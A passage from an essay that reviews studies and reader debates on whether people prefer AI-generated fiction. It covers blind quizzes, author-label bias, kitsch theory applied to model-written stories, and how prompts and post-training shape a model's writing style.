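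The post admires McCarthy's line "As well ask men what they think of stone" because its comparison of war to stone holds in several ways. Both endure, both existed before people, and neither is affected by their opinions. Claude's church scene doesn't attempt a comparison like this, and its dialogue is not very realistic. One commenter replies that stone is about the most obvious symbol of permanence, and that the passage gets its force from its short sentences and the way they turn back on each other. This commenter finds the deeper analogy in Claude's ruined church, which everyone could repair but nobody does. Another commenter prefers Claude's passage outright, and imagines the boy passing the church for years afterwards and remembering what his grandfather told him. The Times offered the line about stone as an example of clunky human phrasing, which dismayed a third commenter, who thought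 it was perhaps the strongest sentence in the quiz.

Readers had a stranger argument about the Le Guin pair. Her wizard warns that "To light a candle is to cast a shadow", which is physically true and fits the old association of light with good and dark with evil. Claude's healers teach that "A fever brought down will rise again somewhere". The post points out that a fever moving elsewhere isn't a cost of the cure, and a commenter who liked several of Claude's other passages thought the line made no sense. A defender answered that in worlds like those of the game *Dungeons & Dragons*, disease can be moved but never destroyed. Someone else had never heard of such a world and said that if one existed, its author would have to tell the reader about it.

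The post argues that in the Mantel pair, each of Mantel's sentences on the power of concealment justifies the one before it, while none of the seven sentences in Claude's version supports any other. Claude's version describes a man whose letters have a surface meaning for spies, a true meaning for the recipient and "a third meaning, hidden even from himself." One commenter thought this passage was really good and found three meanings in the word "letter" alone. Another compared the line about the third meaning to something a teenager might write to sound cool. A third commenter called it both the best idea in the passage and the clearest sign of a bad writer, because the passage neither prepares for it nor develops it.

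Attentive readers also vote for Claude, so skimming does not explain all of its votes. The commenter who found three meanings in the letter rejected the Sagan excerpt for spreading an unscientific idea, and the Mantel excerpt because they considered concealment usually bad advice and praise of it close to devil-worship. Both objections concern what the passages claim. The Times had asked people which sample they liked better, and disagreeing with a text is a good reason to like it less, but a vote cast for that reason is weak evidence of how well Mantel or Claude can write.

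Context also matters, because McCarthy's passage is an excerpt from *Blood Meridian* and Claude's is complete in itself. One participant, who hadn't read the novel, found the judge disorienting and wondered whether readers are supposed to agree with him and whether the rest of the book proves him wrong. Claude's passage about a boy and his grandfather raises no such questions. FlowingData (2026), a site about statistics and charts, adds that passages this short don't require sustained coherence, and that longer ones would probably favour human writers for now.

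A story posted in the same comments, apparently machine-written, tells a father's life through his online reviews of pizzerias, crayons and a removal van. It brought the person who posted it close to tears despite "some continuity errors". The two daughters are sixteen and fifteen in June 2020, but twenty-two and twenty in March 2022. A reader who is enjoying the story can easily miss this, and it doesn't show in any single review. The story includes a divorce, a cancer ward and children growing up, and another commenter replied that some subjects will make people cry unless the writing is exceptionally bad, so tears are poor evidence of good writing.

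Repetition may matter even more than length. A commenter who chose the human passage five times out of five suspects that Claude relies on a few tricks that impress people once or twice and then become tiresome. The owl passage ends "The ground was cold and giving", and the word "giving" alone put the commenter off. Five samples are too few for anyone to tire of a trick. If the commenter is right, people who have read thirty of Claude's passages should like the next one less than newcomers do, which would be easy enough to test.

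### One story each, with a label

Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University avoided some of these problems in a 2026 study in *Judgment and Decision Making*. They used whole short stories, three by people and three by ChatGPT. Each ChatGPT story had a theme similar to that of one of the human stories, so they formed roughly matched pairs, although a similar theme is a looser link than an extracted premise. Each participant read one story. The researchers told half the participants that a person had written their story and half that ChatGPT had, regardless of who actually wrote it, and then asked how good and how absorbing it was.

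The preprint, *Bot or not*, reports 1,498 participants in this first study, and the published version reports 1,682. Participants rated the machine's stories higher on both measures, by 6 per cent for quality and 8 per cent for engagement, according to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers’ tastes* (2026). They also gave higher ratings when they believed that a person had written the story. The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026) reports that ChatGPT stories labelled as human-written were rated highest.

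Three stories a side is a small sample, as five pairs are, and a different choice of human stories might have closed a gap of 6 per cent or doubled it. Other tests mostly point the same way, though. Farrell (2026), in *Do readers prefer AI-generated Italian short stories?*, gave twenty people two stories by ChatGPT-4o and one by the novelist Alberto Moravia, without saying which was which, and the machine's stories got slightly higher average ratings. PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories* describes how the fantasy author Mark Lawrence put eight stories of about 350 words on a blog, some by a machine and the rest by award-winning writers. According to *AI Defeats Bestselling Authors*, 964 people rated them, and the machine had the top story and three of the top four. Lawrence's fans presumably read a good deal of fantasy, so these raters had some interest in the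 form.

At least one study conflicts with the Villanova finding that machine stories absorb people more. Appel, Malecki and colleagues measured "transportation", which is how fully a story's world absorbs a reader's attention. Their 380 readers found ChatGPT's stories and human stories equally entertaining, but were less transported by ChatGPT's, even though the human writers were students. The most likely explanation is that each study used only a few stories, so the results depended heavily on which ones were chosen.

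### Do readers prefer the text or the supposed author?

Max Read, in *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?*, accepts that most people would probably like well-prompted machine prose, but doubts that the Times quiz measured liking. He starts from findings that people want to prefer human writing and will favour whichever text is labelled human. They are also bad at telling which text is human, because they expect people to write smoothly and machines to write oddly. Read argues that quiz-takers therefore decide which passage sounds like a person and then prefer it, so those who vote for Claude do so because they mistake its writing for a human's.

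The quiz encouraged participants to look for a right answer. Its title presented it as a contest between AI and humans, and participants who mostly chose the human passages learned at the end that they were either sharply attuned to great writing or "a lucky guesser", a phrase that implies some choices were correct.

The first of Read's two findings is very well supported. *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) reports sixteen experiments in which 27,491 participants consistently judged creative writing more harshly when they thought a machine had written it. *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (University of Florida, 2024) reported the same penalty whether the true author was a person or a program. Wouter Haverals and Martin Meredith's study tested the bias on style alone, using short rewrites in the manner of Raymond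 Queneau, who told one trivial anecdote in dozens of styles. They asked 556 people and a panel of language models which of two texts better captured a given style, and sometimes swapped the labels. The same text got significantly different ratings depending on its supposed author, according to Princeton's digital humanities centre (Princeton CDH, 2025). The language models were biased too, and Read says their bias was stronger than the people's.

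Two further studies from Villanova give the second finding some support. In them, 905 people read a human and a machine story and guessed where each came from, and overall they did no better than chance. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports accuracy of about 40 per cent in one study and 52 per cent in the other. The lower figure is worse than chance, which suggests that those readers noticed a difference between the stories but drew the wrong conclusion from it.

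However, the first Villanova study is also the best evidence against Read's explanation. The researchers told participants who the author was, so if people liked machine prose only because they mistook it for human prose, the labels should have removed its advantage. But the ChatGPT stories still got higher ratings, averaged over both labels. Some participants may have disbelieved the labels, which could explain a little of the effect, but most of the preference for those six stories seems to come from the stories themselves. Read's account fits the Times quiz better, where people could judge only by style.

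The label effect can be a reasonable response to information, as well as the prejudice that defenders of machine writing see in it and use to justify blind tests. Perceived authenticity had the strongest influence of the factors in the sixteen experiments, and readers who value a story as something a person meant aren't mistaken to value it differently when they see the label. A commenter on Read's newsletter made this point more angrily by observing that antifreeze tastes sweet. People might well choose it over a cracker and water in a blind test, but that would prove nothing about what they want to drink. The comparison assumes that machine prose does some harm readers can't detect, which is the point in dispute, but the commenter is right that a choice made without relevant information isn't always the one that counts.

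An AI label affects readers' ratings more than their behaviour. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 people the beginning of a short story, labelled as written by AI or by a human, then asked how much they would pay, or how much work they would do, to read the rest. The AI label lowered their assessment of the story but did not change how long they spent reading or how much money or work they would give for the ending. Sales of real books are less favourable to AI writing. Holloway, in *AI-Generated Stories Outperform Human Writing in Reader Ratings*, mentions an analysis by Tuhin Chakrabarty of more than 14,000 self-published titles, in which those with signs of AI generation sold fewer copies than the human-written ones. Sales also depend on covers, advertising and an author's existing readers, so this doesn't show that buyers disliked the prose, but it does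 show that texts preferred in blind tests won't necessarily sell better.

Read makes a further point that would hold even if every vote were sincere. The Times quiz has the same form as the comparisons that people make between responses in post-training, so a chatbot that does well in it is doing well at something close to its training exercise. The chatbot may really write well, but its result is a worse guide to how it would do outside the quiz, for instance over the length of a novel, just as an exam mark is a worse guide to what a student knows if the student has practised past papers.

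### Lay readers and experts

Most of these participants were ordinary readers, and the usual explanation for their choices, as Holloway notes, is that they prefer clarity and simplicity to complexity and nuance. The clearest support for this explanation comes from poetry. In 2024 Brian Porter and Edouard Machery had ChatGPT 3.5 imitate ten well-known poets, from Chaucer to a living writer, and asked 1,634 people to pick out the human poems. They were right 46.6 per cent of the time. A second group rated the imitations more highly than the originals. Porter and Machery suggest that non-experts like the machine poems because they are simpler and easier to follow, and mistake the difficulty of the real poems for machine incoherence.

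The shortfall from 50 per cent is small, and most individual guesses must have been close to random, but over some 16,000 guesses chance can't explain it. The poems also came from a model that was already old in 2024 and was given a poet's name but no topic, so it can't have taken a good idea from a particular poem.

Another commenter on Read's newsletter recalls a similar result from long before language models. In the 1920s the critic I. A. Richards gave Cambridge undergraduates poems without the authors' names, and they tended to prefer the mediocre poems and dismiss the difficult ones as incoherent. The commenter concludes that readers need the name and the context to judge properly, and that the Times took away even more than Richards did by cutting whole works down to a paragraph. The result could equally mean that the students needed more practice. Under either explanation, the blind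 preference is real but a poor guide to which poem is better, unless "better" just means easier to like at first sight. Readers may themselves distinguish between liking a text and thinking it good, since people can enjoy a story that they also call kitsch.

It is less clear who the better judges are. At Villanova, people who rated themselves as knowledgeable about AI were better at spotting the machine's story, but those who rated themselves as knowledgeable about fiction were not. Because this finding concerns detection and self-rated expertise, we can't tell from it whether professional critics would have given the stories the same marks.

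*Pron vs Prompt* (2024), by Guillermo Marco, Julio Gonzalo and colleagues, compared GPT-4 with the Argentine novelist Patricio Pron. Each proposed thirty titles and wrote a short text for all sixty. Critics and literary scholars made 5,400 assessments of the texts, using a scheme based on the philosopher Margaret Boden's definition of creativity, and rated Pron's far higher. The researchers concluded that larger models alone would probably not close the gap.

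Comparing this result with the Times quiz doesn't show that experts see what the public misses, because the two tests differ in nearly every other way too. GPT-4 is much older than Claude Opus 4.5, and Pron wrote complete texts for the occasion, while the Times used excerpts. Experts have also since judged models fine-tuned on a single author's books more favorably. A fair comparison would give experts and the public the same pairs of texts.

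In the contest, the experts judged GPT-4's texts more creative when it worked from Pron's titles than when it worked from its own. A title is far shorter than most premises, but it was apparently enough to improve the story. When readers like a text that a model wrote from a human idea, some of the credit may therefore belong to the person who had the idea.

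## The case that the texts are kitsch

Readers in blind tests often enjoy machine-written stories, but critics and quite a few readers complain that such writing feels hollow. Klinge and colleagues argue that both sides are right, because language models produce kitsch. People like kitsch, so a model can win a blind test with a story of little artistic value.

Critics objected to kitsch in literature before the word existed. According to Ortlieb and Carbon's *Kitsch and Perception* (2018), "kitsch" probably comes from a Swabian term for peddling, and painters and art dealers in Munich began using it for cheap pictures some time after 1860. In the early 1800s, more people had learned to read, and peddlers carried crates of mass-produced paperbacks. Literary critics were already calling these books trivial, sentimental and written for quick money.

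### Kulka's three criteria

Klinge and colleagues take their definition from *Kitsch and Art* (1996), Kulka's philosophical study of kitsch in painting, literature, music and architecture. The definition has three criteria. First, the subject must evoke stock emotions, which nearly everyone has had before and feels without thinking. Puppies, sunsets and mothers with babies all qualify. Second, people must recognise the subject instantly and effortlessly, so the work has to be competent and its style conventional. A toddler's copy of the Mona Lisa and a cubist one both fail this test. Third, the work must not substantially enrich people's associations with the subject.

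*A Functional Model of Kitsch and Art* (Ortlieb and Carbon, 2019) uses two paintings from 1928 to show how the criteria differ. Picasso's *The Kiss* has a tender subject, but the lovers look like a pile of perforated stone slabs, so few people would recognise them at once. Magritte's *The Lovers* is realistic, and anyone can see what it shows, but veils cover the lovers' faces. Viewers wonder why, and may end up thinking about their own voyeurism.

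Klinge and colleagues' literary example is a poem that ChatGPT 3.5 wrote for Porter and Machery's study. It imitates Byron and describes a beautiful woman with a broken heart and "eyes that shine like stars above". Unhappy love is a stock emotion, the image is familiar, and readers learn little about unhappy love from it. The poem also borrows some of its effect by reminding readers of Romantic poems that once moved them, as an Eiffel Tower fridge magnet reminds people of Paris.

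In a later essay, *Kitch and Art* (2011), Kulka makes the definition strict by treating each criterion as necessary and all three together as sufficient. He also treats kitsch as a category of its own, with no gradual transition to bad or mediocre art. A clumsy story is therefore not kitsch, and neither is a sentimental, very readable one that changes how its readers see the subject.

Ortlieb and Carbon prefer degrees. For pictures, they propose

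kitschiness = pleasantness of the subject × ease of recognition × conventionality

with each quantity between 0 and 1. The subject has to be pleasant, they argue, because kitsch avoids death, illness, loss and separation. This is awkward for the machine story from the park-bench pair, in which Sam's daughter dies in the street. With invented scores of 0.9 for recognition and conventionality and 0.1 for pleasantness, its kitschiness is about 0.08, while a story about a first kiss that scores 0.9 throughout reaches 0.73.

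The definition in Schmalzried's *The Antinomy of Kitsch* (2024) suits Sam's story better. It counts sadness, pity and sorrow as typical reactions to kitsch, as long as readers can enjoy these feelings and nothing in the work really disturbs them. The ending, in which Sam hopes to honour his daughter's memory, makes the sadness of her death easier to enjoy. The novelist Milan Kundera described this enjoyment as a second tear. People shed the first because it is lovely to see children running on the grass, and the second because it is lovely to be moved by the sight along with everybody else.

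### Why easy reading is pleasant

Psychologists attribute the appeal of kitsch partly to the pleasure people take in things that are easy to perceive and understand. In experiments, people preferred familiar symbols to unfamiliar ones, typical objects to odd ones and clear contours to blurred ones. In 2004, Reber, Schwarz and Winkielman combined such findings in the hedonic fluency model, in which liking rises steadily with ease of processing. Kitsch is easy to process because people see at once what it shows and already know what to think of it.

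Ortlieb and Carbon also draw on a model by Graf and Landwehr (2015) that separates pleasure, which is immediate, from interest, which comes later if people have a reason to go on thinking. Kitsch gives them no such reason. This is roughly the difference between enjoyment and artistic value. A reader can enjoy Sam's story for the two minutes it takes to read and have no reason to think about it again. A story that leaves the reader wondering what became of a missing child may be less pleasant but stay in the mind longer.

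Whether enjoyment should count for less than interest is a separate question. Ortlieb and Carbon regard contempt for easy pleasures as a highbrow prejudice, which they trace to eighteenth-century philosophers who tied beauty to knowledge. Schmalzried likewise thinks that people can call something kitsch without disparaging it.

Most of the evidence on fluency comes from pictures and objects, so applying it to stories is an extrapolation. Ortlieb and Carbon also mention in a footnote that Albrecht and Carbon found in 2014 that fluency strengthens both positive and negative reactions, so unpleasant things can become more unpleasant when they are easier to process. Ortlieb and Carbon can ignore this because they define kitsch as pleasant, but in a story about a dead child, easy reading might make the grief worse.

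The taste for kitsch may also vary with mood. Ortlieb and Carbon expect people to want familiar things when they feel vulnerable and to be curious about strange ones when they feel secure. As preliminary support, they cite two studies in which people found decorative household objects less kitschy after imagining a threat to their existence. If the same holds for fiction, a reader who prefers the human story when feeling secure might prefer the machine's when feeling vulnerable.

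### From training to kitsch

Klinge and colleagues argue that each feature of kitsch follows from the way developers build language models. Early models wrote too badly for their output to pass as either art or kitsch, but competent prose has been normal since about GPT-3. Next-token training also favours conventional phrasing, because such phrasing is common. It should favour stock emotions too, because broad forms of love and grief are bound to appear in the training text more often than any one complicated feeling.

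Post-training on human preferences adds the mass appeal. Klinge and colleagues call this "an engine for promoting outputs with mass appeal".

The last step in Klinge and colleagues' argument is that a model's texts can reflect readers' feelings but can't enrich them. A model draws words from a probability distribution and, they argue, has no inner life, so it has nothing of its own to tell anyone about the subject. Koller, who published an earlier version of the argument alone in November 2025, before the experiment, called the lack of artistic intention "given and trivial".

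Some researchers have given simulated characters an internal monologue, which could be a way to supply an inner life. Klinge and colleagues reply that a language model generates the monologue too, so it is kitsch and leads to more kitsch. But here they assume what they are trying to establish, that text generated by a language model is kitsch.

Gyburg Uhlmann makes the case from literary theory in *The Even Sheen of AI* (2025). As Klinge and colleagues summarise it, Uhlmann considers "kitsch" a more precise word for machine writing than the usual "hallucination" or "bullshit". Models repeat familiar plots and simple structures from their training data, and the homogeneous result stirs readers' feelings without requiring "intellectual involvement". The change of word makes sense for fiction, because a hallucination is a false statement and bullshit is talk indifferent to truth, and neither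 is much of a fault in a made-up story. Uhlmann says little about the technical side of training, so the argument would still hold if Klinge and colleagues were wrong about the cause. But it also gives less reason to expect the next model to write the same way.

### Ten pairs and two rounds of votes

Klinge and colleagues then tested whether readers notice the kitsch, using their ten pairs of prize-winning and GPT-4o stories. In a pilot study, 60 people recruited online read five pairs each, or all ten if they came back for a second round. They didn't know where the stories came from. They chose the kitschier story in each pair and explained in their own words what kitsch is. The GPT-4o stories got 50.7 per cent of the 485 votes for kitschier story, which looks like no difference.

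The explanations showed that participants meant quite different things by the word. Klinge and colleagues sorted the explanations into four groups and wrote a definition for each to use in the main study. In that study, 101 people picked the definition they agreed with most and applied it to five of the same ten pairs. They also chose the story they had enjoyed more in each pair.

| What participants meant by "kitsch" | People in pilot | Machine story kitschier, pilot | People in main study | Machine story kitschier, main study |
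|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock emotions | 20 | 68.2% | 35 | 85.1% |
| Instantly accessible | 4 | 70.0% | 17 | 70.6% |
| Bad art | 19 | 31.0% | 22 | 31.8% |
| Niche taste (quirky, ironic) | 12 | 38.9% | 27 | 42.2% |
| Unclear | 5 | 60.0% | – | – |
| All | 60 | 50.7% | 101 | 59.5% |

Stock emotions and instant accessibility correspond to criteria for kitsch in the academic literature. People who defined kitsch by either of them cast about 80 per cent of their votes for the machine's story as the kitsch one. Those who understood kitsch as bad art usually picked the prize-winning human story.

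Participants enjoyed the machine's story more in 67 per cent of cases, and this share hardly depended on the definition, ranging from about 60 to 72 per cent across the groups. Within the groups, however, the two judgments were connected. Klinge and colleagues used a regression that allowed for differences between readers and between pairs to estimate how likely people were to enjoy the machine's story more.

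| Definition | If they found the human story kitschier | If they found the machine story kitschier |
|---|---|---|
| Stock emotions | 50.0% | 63.8% |
| Instantly accessible | 52.0% | 80.0% |
| Bad art | 90.7% | 28.6% |
| Niche taste | 64.1% | 71.9% |

People who thought of kitsch as bad art were rejecting a story when they called it kitsch. Under the other definitions, people who found the machine's story kitschier were also more likely to enjoy it. Klinge and colleagues suggest that participants may have liked the machine's stories because they were kitschy. The strongest evidence for this is probably that the machine's usual advantage disappeared, at 50 and 52 per cent, when people who used an academic definition found the human story kitschier. That should happen if kitsch was the source of the advantage, but such cases were rare, with only about 25 votes under each definition.

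### What the votes measured

Some of this pattern follows from the definitions. The definition for accessible stories describes kitsch as "skillfully written and pleasant to read", while the one for bad art lists "not fun to read" among the possible faults. Anyone who applied either definition faithfully would connect kitsch with enjoyment in the direction the table shows.

Participants also chose their own definitions, so the groups may differ in taste as well as in vocabulary. Assigning the definitions at random would have separated the two. The overall figure of 59.5 per cent means little because it depends on how many people chose each definition. With the pilot's mix of definitions, the main study's percentages would average about 56 per cent. If one drops the word "kitsch", it is still fairly clear that readers who looked for sentimentality or easy reading mostly found more of it in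 GPT-4o's stories.

Ten pairs is not many, though twice as many as in the *New York Times* quiz. Klinge and colleagues don't report how much the results varied between pairs. If the machine's share had a standard deviation of 15 points across pairs, nearly twice the figure for the quiz, the standard error of the average would be 15/√10, or about 4.7 points. The 67 per cent for enjoyment and the 85 per cent for stock emotions would still be well above half, but the overall 59.5 per cent would be doubtful.

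The question was also comparative, and the kitschier of two stories may not be kitsch. Schmalzried defines something as kitsch if its main function is to let a large number of people enjoy their own emotions, but holds that genuine art can also be kitschy. A novel by Thomas Mann, for example, may contain kitschy passages without being kitsch as a whole. The votes therefore show that GPT-4o's stories are kitschier than the winners, but not whether they are kitsch.

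On Kulka's strict definition, a sentimental and accessible story is kitsch only if it also fails to enrich its subject. The experiment hardly addressed enrichment. Nobody asked participants whether a story had changed how they thought about grief or addiction, though the definition of accessible stories did mention not having to rethink one's perspective. Whether a story enriches its subject would also depend partly on the reader. Ortlieb and Carbon point out that a garden gnome can enrich the associations of a child who has never seen one. Similarly, someone who has read few stories about addiction may learn something from Sam's story.

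The study's conditions also favoured pleasure over interest. The instructions asked participants to answer spontaneously and allowed them to vote before they had finished reading. On average they spent 22 minutes on ten stories totalling roughly 4,700 words, which is about normal reading speed and leaves hardly any time to think. It would be worth asking the same people a week later which stories they remembered and which they would read again. Klinge and colleagues themselves warn that asking readers which version they like better is not enough to measure artistic value.

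### A premise keeps the subject and drops the treatment

The method of generating the machine's stories may itself have pushed them towards kitsch. Kulka observes that the subject of a kitsch painting matters more than how it is depicted. Likewise, the extraction prompt kept the emotional subject but removed most of the treatment that might have enriched it. In the park-bench example, the premise even named the emotions. The writing prompt then gave no instructions about quality, originality or the intended reader.

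A person given "heartbreaking guilt and despair" and a limit of 450 words might well write something sentimental too. Klinge and colleagues didn't give human writers the same task, so their results can't separate the model's effect from the premise's. They also compared competition winners with single, unrevised attempts, which would probably favour the winners even if people had written the attempts. But many people who ask a chatbot for a story presumably type one short sentence and accept the result. The experiment may represent that use quite well, even if it is a poor guide to the best a model can do.

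### Whether training makes kitsch inevitable

Klinge and colleagues call kitsch an "almost necessary consequence" of how developers train models, and find it hard to imagine a training method that would avoid it. Their argument supports a weaker claim, that models tend to write kitsch unless someone steers them away from it.

A perfect next-word predictor would give every continuation the probability it has in human writing, given the text so far. Sampling from it would produce unusual phrases as often as people write them, so next-word prediction does not by itself make writing conventional. The preceding text also matters. An odd sentence is the most probable continuation of a page of Joyce, while nineteen abstract words about guilt and loss probably lead to something like a dark room and a streetlight. Real models are imperfect predictors, and software that discards improbable words makes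 their writing even more conventional, but users of many models can change this setting.

The argument from preference training depends on whose preferences developers use. If they average the choices of many ordinary raters, the model will learn to please ordinary readers. The same method could reward what critics or novelists prefer, and *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* has already trained a reward model on professional writers' edits. A language model trained this way might learn only to imitate the outward marks of sophistication, which would still be kitsch. But experiments would have to show this, because it doesn't follow from the use of human preferences.

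Klinge and colleagues also generalise from one model, GPT-4o. They consider it representative because it was then the latest in the GPT series, which most studies of readers' preferences had used. This is a good reason to connect their result with those studies, but a weaker reason to extend it to other companies' models or to models from late 2026.

Astral Codex Ten's *Nostalgebraist's Hydrogen Jukeboxes*, an essay on machine fiction, lists habits that several models share. One is "An overwhelming reliance on cliche"; the model apparently picks at random from 20 or 30 stock images such as shadows, echoes and rivers. Another is joining something abstract to something concrete. According to the essay, stories by DeepSeek's R1 are so alike that readers can recognise the style after about ten samples. This writing is conventional, but much of it is not effortless to read, unlike GPT-4o's plain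 account of Sam and his whiskey. Cliché therefore seems to be a common problem, while kitsch in Kulka's sense may fit some models better than others.

### Intention and the person who chooses the premise

The lack of intention is the only reason Klinge and colleagues give for thinking that machine texts never enrich their subjects, so their argument depends on it. In *The Seductive Allure of Generative AI for Storytelling*, Jockers takes a similar view of writing in general, arguing that a writer chooses one word over a dozen plausible others for reasons that may be emotional, ethical or artistic, "but never probabilistic".

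Schmalzried gives reasons to think that intention is the wrong test for kitsch. People can recognise kitsch without knowing what its maker wanted. Some makers sincerely try to make art but produce kitsch because they lack skill or misunderstand what art is. A sunset has no intention behind it either, and nobody calls it fake art. Some philosophers define kitsch as imitation art that its makers mean to pass off as real, but on that definition a model without intentions couldn't produce any.

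Grba (2026), in *Bizarre Love Triangle*, finds kitsch even in ambitious work by professional artists who use generative AI. For the science fiction film *Report 5923*, the duo y7 fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on a novel by Ursula K. Le Guin and passages from their favourite theorists, then used the model to write the script. They also made the main character an old woman to get around an image model's bias toward young women. Grba still found the film full of the tools' mannerisms. This is one critic's judgment, mostly of images, and many readers would dispute Grba's view that Le Guin's own prose is partly to blame.

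Readers can also find something in a text that nobody put there. The commenter on the Times quiz who found three meanings in Claude's use of the word "letter" had arguably learned something about letters. Asking readers is the way to find out whether a text enriches its subject, because that depends on its effect on them.

In Klinge and colleagues' experiment, no person chose the premises, so the main human intention behind Sam's story was Kelly Railton's, reduced to nineteen words. People who write with a model usually choose the premise themselves. Gottschling, in *Rhetoric and Generative AI*, describes such writing as a joint product of machine probability and human *inventio*, classical rhetoric's term for working out what to say. A premise can therefore express an intention, but it contains few decisions. Someone who types twenty words and accepts a 450-word story has left over 400 words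 to the model, and by Jockers's standard there are no reasons behind them. If the same person cuts the hopeful ending, rejects three drafts and rewrites the opening, they make many more of the decisions.

Klinge and colleagues think that a person with something new to express can use a model well. They predict kitsch with confidence only where people try to remove themselves from the process entirely. Someone who types a premise and accepts the first result comes close to doing that.

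## The case that the prompt and the training are at fault

Klinge and colleagues gave GPT-4o a nineteen-word prompt and took the first story it wrote. One objection is that this tests the prompt as much as the model. Given only a topic, the model has to invent nearly everything else, and it does so in the style its developers trained into it. On this view, a more detailed prompt or different training would change the verdict.

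The claims that the prompt is at fault and that the training is at fault need separate evidence, because a richer prompt does not change the model, and retraining can change the story even if the prompt stays the same.

Hardly anyone disputes that language models have a default style. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) quotes the novelist Vauhini Vara, who calls ChatGPT's voice "polite, predictable, inoffensive, upbeat". *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) connects the predictability to post-training. The study used seven checkpoints (saved stages of a model's training) from two families of small models, ranging from base model to finished assistant. Each checkpoint wrote 200 stories from ten bare prompts, such as one about the last phone call ever made. The stories became more predictable with post-training,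 but when the models judged pairs of stories, their preference for predictable ones hardly increased. If this holds for larger models, an assistant may still judge less predictable stories favourably even though it no longer writes them.

### What fuller content adds

The content experiment in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* is the most direct test of the prompt's effect. Replacing 30-word prompts with prompts of about 180 words raised the newest models' median scores to about 7 out of 10. A reward model gave these scores, so the strength of this evidence depends on how reliable that model is.

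The reward model's training data began with 1,000 machine-written paragraphs that professional writers had edited, each marked from 1 to 10 before and after editing. The model learned to pick the edited version of each pair and to predict the marks. It agreed with 74 per cent of 4,729 human judgments of writing quality, while GPT-4o agreed with 41 per cent, which is below chance. In a separate test, nine professional writers ranked drafts and edited versions. They preferred the higher-scoring text 55 per cent of the time when the scores were within half a point of each other, and 80 per cent of the time when the gap was more than three points.

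For the content experiment, the researchers had to retrain the reward model, because all the good writing in its training data had begun as machine output. They added 100 paragraphs by five award-winning authors, each marked 10, and 80 that writing students had published in literary magazines, each marked 7.5. A model can learn to reproduce these marks by recognising human prose, whatever its quality. Before retraining, it was already right 99.8 per cent of the time when it compared human passages with machine imitations, but only 67 per cent of the time when both texts were human. The experiment also included passages by the five award-winning authors.

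So the gap between the models and the award-winning authors, whose median score was 8.9, may partly reflect how machine-like the models' prose was. The comparison between short and long prompts is more reliable, since machines wrote both sets of texts. Even there, a description half to three quarters as long as the passage may carry over some of the author's phrasing, which the reward model would presumably score higher.

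*StoryAlign* reports a worse result for the original reward model. It picked the best of four stories for a premise 24 per cent of the time, about as often as guessing would. However, the model had been trained on single paragraphs, and a complete story also depends on its plot. Most of the correct answers came from the votes of four language models, which people then checked. GPT-4o, which had predicted the writers' judgments very badly, was the best of the existing judges on this test, at 66 per cent. The two tests evidently favour different kinds of writing, and a score of 7 out of 10 comes from only one of them.

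### Whose quality it is

Even if longer prompts do produce better stories, a 180-word description of a 300-word passage contains most of what its author decided to put in, usually in the same order. In the Christmas passage, the author came up with a daughter who makes an excuse to avoid a holiday with her father's new family. A model that writes this up competently deserves credit for the sentences, but the better story is largely the author's. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* comes close to saying this when it concludes that models write poorly unless "spoonfed with original content".

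The writing students' median of 8.6 from the same descriptions supports the same conclusion, since it is well above the 7.5 that the researchers had assigned to published student work. Good material may have raised the students' scores, or the reward model may simply score human prose highly.

Nobody asked the students to write from the 30 words, so we don't know whether such a short prompt would have lowered their scores too. If they had still scored above 8, the short prompt would be a poor explanation for the models' weakness, whereas a drop to 6 would make that weakness look much more like a difficulty all writers have with short prompts.

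### One line or an invented author

A prompt can also be more detailed without containing any of the plot. Wilkens (2026), in *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies*, had GPT-5 write opening chapters of prize-worthy literary novels, science fiction and mysteries. The basic prompt was a one-line request for such a chapter. The complex prompt told the model to behave as an expert novelist, asked for formal innovation and original themes, and required a plan and character descriptions before the chapter. It also included a short biography of an imaginary author, loosely based on a real one. Ian McEwan's counterpart, for example, was born in Portsmouth in 1950, grew up abroad in a military family and studied at Bristol and Lancaster.

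Wilkens converted each text into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content, form and style, and measured how similar the vectors were. A similarity score closer to 1 means the texts are more alike.

| Genre | Written by | Likeness to one another | Likeness to human novels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize fiction | People | 0.635 | – |
| Prize fiction | GPT-5, complex prompt | 0.580 | 0.541 |
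| Prize fiction | GPT-5, basic prompt | 0.682 | 0.525 |
| Science fiction | People | 0.653 | – |
| Science fiction | GPT-5, complex prompt | 0.601 | 0.554 |
| Science fiction | GPT-5, basic prompt | 0.665 | 0.511 |
| Mystery | People | 0.647 | – |
| Mystery | GPT-5, complex prompt | 0.610 | 0.564 |
| Mystery | GPT-5, basic prompt | 0.657 | 0.486 |

The complex prompts brought the chapters closer to human novels in all three genres, though the difference is tiny for prize fiction. They also made the chapters less alike, apparently even less alike than the human novels. I am wary of that last comparison because each human vector is an average over a whole novel, while each machine vector covers a single chapter. Averaging smooths out the peculiarities of individual passages, so it probably makes the novels look more alike than their opening chapters would.

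Wilkens didn't test the parts of the complex prompt separately, but most of the variety in the chapters seems to have come from changing the invented author. Prize-fiction chapters that shared a biography had a likeness of 0.71, higher than the 0.68 for the one-line prompt, so reusing one elaborate prompt seems to produce chapters at least as similar as the one-line prompt does. The variety among the invented authors came from the 233 real authors they were based on.

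Some instructions had little effect. Telling GPT-5 to write as if it were a particular year between 2005 and 2016 made no measurable difference, and chapters meant to be 5,000 words averaged about 10,500. The word "not" distinguished the machine chapters from prize-nominated novels more than any other word. The machine chapters also used "wrote", "sentence" and "paper" unusually often, perhaps because each prompt described a writer.

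All of this measures resemblance, and a chapter can resemble prize-winning fiction without being good. This hardly matters for the study's purpose, because Wilkens wants texts that can stand in for literature in experiments, as a simulated storm stands in for a real one. But we can't tell from the study whether the complex prompts produced better chapters.

### The same instructions in pieces

Many people ask for a story, read it, and then add what they forgot, instead of writing a full brief first. In *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing*, Singh, Eyasir and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects the result. They gave each of 160 story briefs to six small open-weight models (models that anyone can download), once as a single message and once split across five to nine messages, with a new draft after each. They assessed only the last draft.

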